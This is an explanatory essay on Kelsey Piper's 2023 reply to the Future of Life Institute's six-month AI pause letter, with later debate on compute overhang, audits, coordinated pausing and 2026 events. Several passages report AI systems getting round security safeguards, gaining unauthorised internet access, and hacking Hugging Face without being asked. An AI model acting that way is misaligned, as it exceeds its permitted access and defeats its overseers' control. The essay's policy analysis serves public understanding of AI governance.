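# Kelsey Piper's "Is it time for a pause?" and the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training

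## What did the letter ask for, and what did Piper answer?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied almost at once with a blog post, *Is it time for a pause?* (2023). Piper thought companies were developing AI too fast and wanted them to slow down, but she was much less sure that this pause would help. She expected the most important pause to come later.

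The letter responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, write and program. Developers produce such a model in a training run, often lasting months, in which many chips process the data and adjust the model. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute. By 2023 developers had found that more compute tended to produce more capable models, but they could not predict exactly what a bigger model would be able to do.

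Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

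### The demand

The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The pause was to last at least six months. The letter set no maximum and no specific test for a lab to pass before resuming training. It included the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that the greater the possible effects, the more confident they should be.

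The signatories also proposed how to use the six months. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up new AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, settle who is liable when AI causes harm, and publicly fund safety research. Two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that companies then racing one another would use the pause to agree on a safer way to proceed.

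The signatories feared that machines might flood the public with propaganda, automate even the jobs people find fulfilling, or one day outnumber and replace human beings, and that civilisation might lose control of its future. They wrote that decisions about whether to take such risks should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their compute grew. The signatories replied that "that point is now".

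The proposed pause was narrower than much of the argument for it. It would have stopped only training runs beyond GPT-4's level, which the institute itself said very few developers could attempt. Research on existing models and the use of products already on the market could have continued.

The letter does not define "more powerful." In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute proposed using the total compute of a training run as a stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold, but it named no figure. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

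Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* also listed Andrew Yang, a 2020 US presidential candidate, and Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The number of signatures eventually passed 30,000. Some early ones were false because the text leaked onto social media before the planned release and people added others' names without their consent. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also acknowledged that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole text.

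The institute's page is dated 22 March 2023, but the letter became public a week later. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reports in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that he signed on 29 March. Press coverage began the same day.

### Piper's argument

Piper was then a writer at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that takes its inspiration from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited time and money. She also kept a blog about AI, Planned Obsolescence, with the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra has a long-standing interest in how fast AI will advance, and later debated it with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

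The audio version of *Is it time for a pause?* is from 30 March 2023, the day after the letter came out. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, is from 6 April, when the Forum's staff reposted it with permission. The earlier date fits the text, since Piper refers to a letter "released on Wednesday" and 29 March was a Wednesday. So she was probably writing before the institute had published its FAQ. The audio feed credits both Cotra and Piper, but the Forum copy names only Piper, and the opinions in it are hers.

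Piper starts with the forecasts of people who build powerful AI systems, many of whom expected to reach one that "forever changes our world" within three to five years. She thought they were reasonably likely to be wrong, though she wasn't sure, and she began to suspect they would be right if given fifteen or twenty years. Her case for slowing down therefore depends only on a real chance that the time is short.

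Piper's next concern was alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. She worried that a misaligned AI would eventually take control from humans. She called the challenges "very much solvable" but thought it quite possible that people would not solve them in time. She was far more hopeful if people had twenty years to work on them than if they had five.

More time would help, but much AI research is too scattered to slow by decree, because it happens in companies, universities and nonprofits and all over the internet. Training much larger language models is different, and Piper singled it out as the one kind of work it might make sense to hold back. If labs agreed to pause that training, researchers could use the extra time to study the models they already had.

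People had speculated about alignment for decades with little to experiment on. Piper thought that with GPT-4, models had become capable enough for useful experiments. Researchers could try to understand how they worked, change their behaviour, measure their abilities and notice when they were deceptive or manipulative. She called the moment "an obvious golden age for alignment work" and expected that five years of it could bring a lot of progress. By this reasoning, a year's delay was worth more after GPT-4 than it would have been ten years earlier.

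In Piper's ideal world, labs would have paused right after GPT-4 to test and reflect, then made their models slightly bigger and paused again, repeating this as they moved slowly towards AI that could transform the world. Up to this point, her view is close to the signatories'.

Piper differed from the letter on what to do in the world as it was. She wrote that the most important thing was to pause when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely", and then to take as long as alignment research needed, using the existing models to help. She saw a pause in 2023 as valuable mostly as a step towards that later one.

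This considerably changes the case for the letter. If GPT-4 had made research time so valuable, a pause in 2023 ought to have been worthwhile for the research alone. Piper answers that a few months off would not gain much by themselves. The gain would have to come from what people built in those months, such as binding standards, good tests for dangerous models and a wider public debate, because these would still be there at the decisive moment. The later pause would also be hard to call, because whoever calls it must judge a model before anyone has trained it. Piper herself described recognising the brink as the "harder, more complicated task".

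About the letter itself she had four worries:

- She would rather see labs commit to third-party audits, in which an outside body tests each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities, than ask for pauses, which are hard to enforce.
- A single six-month pause might be too small a request, and she could not tell whether it would open the way to larger efforts or mislead people about what the problem requires.
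- Labs might waste the time and go straight back to building powerful models, which would leave the public thinking that the pause had been an empty gesture.
- The burden would fall unevenly, because OpenAI was perhaps the only lab able to train beyond GPT-4 within six months, and its rivals could use the time to catch up and so make the race fiercer.

Piper's list omits compute overhang, the idea that unused computing power builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards. A reader raised it the next day in a comment on the Forum copy. Piper also doesn't address the attacks on the letter from people who wanted AI to advance faster, or from scholars who thought the signatories were worrying about the wrong harms.

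Despite her doubts, Piper wrote that she had no strong opinion about whether people should sign, and she suspected that many signatories shared those doubts. She wrote that the letter's effect was uncertain: "it might help, or it might hurt". She sympathized with the call for a pause and thought it was great news that the idea of slowing AI down had become much more mainstream in the previous six months.

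Piper discussed motives in a footnote. Musk was reportedly working on a competitor to OpenAI, so a cynic could suppose he wanted everyone else to stop while his own lab caught up. Piper did not think that was the full explanation, but she did believe that many people at large labs were looking for safety measures that would also serve their commercial interests.

### What she has said since

By early 2025 the politics had shifted away from AI safety. That February, US vice president J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety". Piper discussed the speech in Reason's interview *Kelsey Piper*, dated 13 February. The interview covered government oversight, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, the technology race between the United States and China, and the risk of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at everything.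 One chapter is titled "The reckless pace of AI development", which is the programme's wording but resembles her complaint of 2023.

Later that year she left Vox for The Argument, a new magazine, as she told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie in *Prestige media, new media, and the US government, with Kelsey Piper*. Her fullest later statement on AI risk is *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), her review in The Argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and that the world must ban it.

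Piper agreed with "about half" of the book. She thought a superintelligence with its own long-term goals and no particular wish to keep humans alive would be able to destroy humanity, and that human plans to contain it would fail much as small children's plans to outwit their parents do. She was not persuaded that developers could never shape what an AI wants. She also thought the book had failed to show that the world could not afford to wait for further warning signs. She guessed that the labs would produce systems that were superintelligent in some respects but far from it in general.

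She was blunter about policy than in 2023. "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs," she wrote. She wanted the United States to ban companies from building superintelligence and to work with other countries to stop anyone else from building it. But she was not optimistic about a worldwide ban, at least without proof that superintelligence was possible, near and impossible to control. Yudkowsky had mocked moderates for warning that AI might end life on Earth and then asking companies to accept voluntary audits. Piper, whose first preference in 2023 had been for labs to sign up to audits, cheerfully counted herself among the moderates.

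The plan in Piper's 2023 post was to make the decisive pause just before AI became dangerous, which works only if someone can see that point coming. In her later review in The Argument, Piper admitted she was "certainly not sure" the world would get advance warning of a dangerous AI. She didn't conclude that the pause should come earlier, but her doubt makes waiting look riskier than it did in the post.

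In April 2026 she returned to the extinction debate on a podcast, *Kelsey Piper on Whether AI Will Kill Us All* (2026), where she also discussed whether AI will make biological weapons easier to build and how effective altruism had influenced her thinking. In September she wrote *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026). By then AI systems had carried out elaborate hacks that nobody had asked them for. Piper wrote that the leading labs intended to hand the work of developing AI to AI, though one might have expected them to respond by having humans supervise the next generation more closely. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept to their schedules, the human part in that work would shrink rapidly over the following two years. She wanted the government to regulate both companies.

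Piper's view of the problem has hardly changed since 2023. She thinks companies are building powerful AI faster and more carelessly than is good for anyone. But while in 2023 she hoped labs would commit to audits and was unsure about a six-month pause, by 2025 she wanted the law to forbid them to build superintelligence at all. Her attention has also shifted from the size of the next training run to whether people or AI will do the research.

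## Would six months without larger training runs have made AI safer?

Six months without larger training runs probably wouldn't have made AI much safer, judging from what companies did next and from later attempts to model delays. No major lab stopped, so nobody has direct evidence. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported almost exactly six months after the letter that work on AI was "still charging ahead".

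Piper worried that the request was too small, that labs might waste the time and that the burden would fall almost entirely on OpenAI. As part of that last worry, she predicted how the pause could backfire, and parts of her prediction can be checked against release dates.

### How the pause could have backfired

In Piper's scenario, OpenAI obeys the letter. The pause doesn't affect most other labs, because it only stops training runs larger than GPT-4's, and they can't yet do those. They use the six months to rush out GPT-4-sized models. When the pause ends, OpenAI has lost much of its lead and feels more pressure to get ahead, so it does a larger training run than it had planned.

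Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, made a related argument on Twitter, which a reader quoted under Piper's post. He thought a smaller lead would make OpenAI less careful, because companies in a tight race have a reason to cut corners on safety. He added that better algorithms keep making powerful models cheaper to train, so a cap on size holds back the leader while becoming easier for newcomers to reach.

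A weak point in the scenario is that a pause at OpenAI would give its rivals no extra chips or engineers, and they were already trying to catch up. OpenAI would have lost at most six months of its lead, and only if it would otherwise have spent those months on a bigger run. Apparently it had no such plan, since Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

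The models released over the next two years show how the race went without a pause. Epoch AI estimates their training compute in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
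| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 35 to 46 | 17 to 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 | 3 |

Some of these figures are rough because developers often publish too little for a direct calculation. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for Claude 3 Opus comes from test scores, so its place slightly below GPT-4 is weak evidence that it used less compute.

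Piper's guess that only OpenAI could train a model beyond GPT-4 during the six months was probably wrong. Epoch AI dates Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 6 December 2023, a little over eight months after the letter, and a run of that size takes months. Google had said in May that it was training Gemini. A real pause would probably have interrupted Google's run too, so the burden would have fallen less unevenly than Piper feared.

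She was right to expect that rivals would catch up, but they did so without a pause. Google trained a model with more compute than GPT-4 within nine months of GPT-4's release, and Anthropic had roughly matched GPT-4's compute after a year. OpenAI did not respond with an enormous run. GPT-4.5 used perhaps three times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, from xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, the same year he signed the letter.

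None of this is direct evidence of what a six-month pause would have done. But if OpenAI was going to lose its lead in compute anyway, there was less of a lead for a pause to erase.

### What people did with the six months

Piper thought the value of a pause depended on what people built during it. Governments had those six months whether or not the labs paused, so what they did gives some idea of how much could be done in that time.

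The public debate she wanted arrived quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing widespread public concern. Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI for November. Binding standards took longer. The European Union's strengthened AI law was still a draft. In the United States, AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that these commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

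A pause might have put more pressure on governments and freed staff at the labs to work on tests. But six months of unusually intense attention produced no binding American or European rule for frontier models, which supports Piper's suspicion that the request was too small. The Decoder reported that by then Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was calling for a halt to more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards, however long the agreement took.

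### Compute overhang

One problem with a longer pause is compute overhang. Barnett thought that the longer a ban on large training runs lasted, the more AI capabilities would jump when it ended, because chips would improve in the meantime and companies might buy many more of them. He thought AI was safest when it advanced in small steps, because researchers could then test their safety ideas on slightly stronger models each time. After a long ban, they might have to get everything right on the first try.

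A simple calculation shows how much the length matters. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* uses a growth rate of four times a year for training compute. Suppose the largest run a company can afford keeps growing at that rate during a pause. After *t* years the company can train with 4*ᵗ* times as much compute as before:

- After six months, the jump is 4^0.5, or twofold. Starting from GPT-4, that allows a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra.
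- After two years, the jump is 4², or sixteenfold. That allows a run of about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the lower estimate for Grok 3, with no models in between.

A twofold jump in compute is not unusual, since GPT-4 used about eight times as much as PaLM, which Google had released a year earlier. Overhang is therefore a poor objection to a six-month pause, though it is a better objection to the longer pause that someone might propose after deciding that six months is too short.

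Governments could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. Barnett accepted that this was possible in theory but thought it very risky to rely on. For instance, a war might lead the United States to drop the limit overnight to get powerful AI first. He also expected fear of the jump to make people extend the ban, which would make the eventual jump bigger.

The calculation assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same pace. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), used a much slower growth rate because she counted only improvements in the chips themselves. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, which adds only about 15 percent in six months. Most of the fourfold annual growth must then come from companies spending more and training for longer, and a pause could discourage the spending.

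*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 reply to the overhang argument, emphasizes this point. A pause would reduce demand for chips, and therefore investment in better chips and the factories that make them. Fewer people would enter the field. After the pause, labs would have to work through all these bottlenecks, some of which they could clear only one after another.

Several readers were unconvinced because they thought the only realistic pause was a cap on the largest runs, which would let companies keep buying chips to serve their existing models. One reader multiplied better chips, better algorithms and rising budgets and got a 32,000-fold jump after three years. That figure depends on a 64-fold gain from chips alone, whereas Belrose's rate would give little more than a doubling. Still, the readers have a point about short pauses, since few chipmakers would cancel a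 factory and few students would choose another career over six months' delay.

Labs would also have to be able to use the extra compute immediately. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares two simple possibilities. In one, a lab that resumes training catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays it by a full year. AI Impacts expects a result somewhere in between. Labs learn from each run how to do a bigger one, and stronger models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for the next. The practical work also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product, although a lab could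 do some of that work during a pause.

A sudden rebound would have little historical precedent. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a researcher searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a technology that leapt ahead after outside events had stopped it. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stalled with the Second World War while aircraft engines kept improving, and records rose very fast for two years after a jet-powered car first took the title in 1963, but they did not quite return to the old trend. The researcher suggested that governments seldom lift a ban completely. When American scientists ended their temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines. This is only limited reassurance about the pause the letter asked for first, because a voluntary agreement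 among competing companies would be easier to abandon than a law.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that even a real overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the delay gained. For six months and a twofold jump, both the speed-up and the delay are small.

### Would GPT-4 have been enough to study?

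Belrose had another objection, which applies even if no overhang builds up. She thought alignment research depended on feedback, because researchers correct their methods by trying them on models and seeing what goes wrong. During a pause they could only test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, "which we can already align pretty well". She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on. She thought their early theories did little good and may have done harm, and that a pause would bring back the same conditions.

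Piper, by contrast, thought GPT-4 had ended that shortage of things to study. The disagreement is about how long researchers could keep learning new things from a model like GPT-4.

Piper has the better case on a six-month pause. GPT-4 had been out for two weeks when the letter appeared, and researchers had barely begun to study it. Belrose's evidence comes from years when researchers had no comparable model. Belrose's claim that GPT-4 was already well aligned also depends on what counts as alignment. She treated jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into producing harmful material, as a separate problem of robustness. Critics replied that a model's good behaviour does not establish what goals it has. If so, researchers still had plenty to investigate. The main difficulty for outside researchers would have been access, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4's parameters and they could study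 only its answers.

Belrose's objection is stronger against the five years of research that Piper imagined, because some problems appear only in more capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Researchers could hardly have learned how to prevent such a breach by studying GPT-4 alone.

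### How much time does a training delay buy?

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, prompted Lifland (2026) to estimate the effect of such a delay. The estimate, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, comes from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

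The same group got a very different result for a waiting period, in which a company trains a new model but waits 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. This delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

The pretraining delay achieves so little because most of the work goes on. Researchers keep running experiments, finding better algorithms, and improving existing models through post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. When the delayed run starts, it benefits from what they have learned, which makes up for much of the lost time. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

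A waiting period before labs can use each new model would slow research, because labs now use their models to help build the next ones and would always be working with an older model than their best. The delays would accumulate, since the rule applies again to each new model. But Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that labs would carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. They calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

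Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees the six weeks differently. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a six-week delay can take away much of a company's lead and still hardly change when the world gets dangerous AI.

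All these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check on that model.

The numbers also don't apply to 2023, because conditions were too different. AI models did very little AI research then, so a waiting period would have achieved almost nothing. Post-training was less advanced, and labs relied more on bigger pretraining runs for progress. Stopping those runs for six months might therefore have caused a longer delay than the roughly nine to thirteen days we get by scaling up the 2026 model's two or three days in proportion, especially if every lab had taken part.

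As Fortune (2023) noted, the letter, like Anthropic's delay, left companies free to refine their existing systems. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) counts the compute that labs use for experiments as well as for training runs, and the letter would not have restricted most of those experiments. Any delay from the letter would also have depended on each company's plans. If Altman's account was accurate, OpenAI could have fully complied without delaying GPT-5, while Google would have had to interrupt Gemini.

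## Are audits, or a pause saved for later, more workable?

The audits that Piper preferred have proved easier to start than a pause, but as of December 2026 a bad result is still rarely enough to stop a training run. Nobody has tried the long pause she wanted just before AI could replace humans, although some of the companies that would have to carry it out now want a way to slow down.

### How a failed test could stop training

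Audits become as hard to enforce as pauses once a model fails one, because somebody then has to make the developer stop. In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out what could happen at that point. Their scheme, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, relies on dangerous-capability evaluations. These test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as manipulating people or developing a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

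1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer locks the model down, finds out why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Developers resume work only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

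The third step deals with Piper's worry about an uneven burden. If everyone complies, a company that finds a danger in its own model doesn't fall behind by admitting it.

This pause would cover more than the one in the open letter. Developers would stop training the model, hold back similar models from release, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. But it would start only after a failed test. ARC Evals, an independent testing group now called METR, tested a version of GPT-4 before its release and concluded that it lacked the dangerous capabilities the group was looking for. Given that result, training could have continued in spring 2023 under this scheme.

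Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor, or be legally required to test and pause. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law. A shared auditor could avoid some of these legal problems by reporting a failed test to the other developers itself.

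The hardest problem is deciding what counts as failure. The threshold has to be high because a halt is so disruptive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett propose no threshold and call the balance an open question. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though this is easier to agree on while nobody has defined "sufficiently".

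### What became of audits

Companies began with promises about their own conduct. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote similar frameworks, which list capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios, the company now promises to hold back dangerous AI only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The promise therefore lapses when rivals catch up, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Alaga and Schuett's third step was meant to solve this problem, but no company can take it alone.

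Anthropic has since asked for laws that would bind its rivals too. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay together with a company proposal for legislation on testing frontier models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal as a call for binding audits.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Losing the European market would hurt a developer but wouldn't by itself end a training run. The Next Web also reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests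 on unreleased models. Piper wanted oversight to begin before developers trained a dangerous model.

Another approach is to put auditors inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. They would examine the training process as well as the finished models, check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

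Amodei said this was needed because, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took that line as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

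Better access doesn't remove the limits of testing. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something. Before Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the company, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards. Nobody found a universal method, but Anthropic still expected that somebody eventually would. Predicting how a model will behave in situations that no tester has tried is even harder. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

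Testing can also do damage. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a third party had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had removed the model's usual safeguards against hacking for the test.

Lifland supports mandatory audits and thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models. But he expects officials to face contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models one at a time when they reach a dangerous level. A cap can take effect without proof that a particular model is unsafe.

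### The models that went offline in June 2026

The United States soon showed what can happen when a government acts without an agreed threshold. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer. Reports that the government banned the models are therefore slightly inaccurate, because the order covered only foreign nationals. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

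The government apparently feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could find without it. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Because the government published neither its test nor its threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the models failed.

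The restrictions ended on 30 June. As part of the settlement, Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The United States moved closer to auditing models before release, but through private dealings with individual companies. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no other way to act.

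Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called the episode a "clown show" but welcomed it as proof that governments can pause AI. It did show that a government can force a leading company to act within hours, but withdrawing a model is different from halting training. A withdrawn model still exists, so thieves could steal it and its developer may be able to use it internally. The company can also go on training the next one, and Anthropic mentioned no limit on training in its account of the order. The danger Piper feared, that an AI escapes human control, could arise before the public gets access.

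A withdrawal is also much easier to check than a pause in training. Any customer can see that a service has stopped working, but outsiders would need inspectors or reliable reports to know whether a training run inside a data centre had stopped.

### Now or at the brink?

A reader summarised Barnett's political argument for saving the pause under Piper's post. The world may tolerate only so much delay, so it might be better to save the pause for seriously dangerous systems.

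However, MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, expects a pause to become harder once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people. Such systems would be worth so much that companies would lobby hard to keep improving them. A company thinking of stopping alone would be sure to lose profit, while the danger would remain uncertain, and that pressure would distort its judgement. The economy might also have changed too much for a plan made years earlier to still fit.

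Piper expected existing models to help with safety research. Dickens's most serious objection to her argument is that an AI that can do this can also speed up work on making AI more capable. He thinks it would probably help more with capabilities, because progress there is easier to measure. Such an AI would also make a pause harder to police. If one person with a good model could do what once took a team of specialists, inspectors would have far more places to search.

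Events in 2026 support part of this. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Companies also have more money at stake. A reader of Dickens's post asked how a stock market listing would affect a pause, and Anthropic went public in November. Less than two weeks later it announced that it had delayed its next training run. A company with shareholders can therefore still slow down a little, but a halt with no end date would cost those shareholders far more.

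There is a good reply to Dickens, part of which he raises himself. Many people already dislike AI, and if it takes their jobs, they may demand a pause strongly enough to outweigh the companies' money. The risks are also easier to see now than in 2023. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

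Amodei also used the new evidence to argue that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" at the time. Earlier models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He wrote that today's models were an almost endless source of insight. Piper had already seen GPT-4 as the start of a golden age for alignment research.

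He is right that researchers have much more to study now. But he also said the question in 2023 was always what people would do with the extra time, and the open letter had proposed using it to set up outside audits and new regulators. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking for mandatory audits and a government agency with the power to act on them. Such measures could have been useful even if researchers had little to learn from GPT-4 itself.

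### Preparing to slow down

By mid-2026 some AI companies were openly discussing a slowdown. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, Anthropic thought a pause would require the leading labs to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed.

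Many of their employees agreed that these tools did not yet exist. In late July, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count that almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind lab.

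The letter fits Piper's view well, since she had valued an early pause mostly as preparation for a later one. Its modest request also helps explain why so many insiders could sign it. Soares, co-author of the book Piper reviewed in 2025, thought the letter badly understated the danger. He saw little use in developing "security measures" against machines that were already improving themselves.

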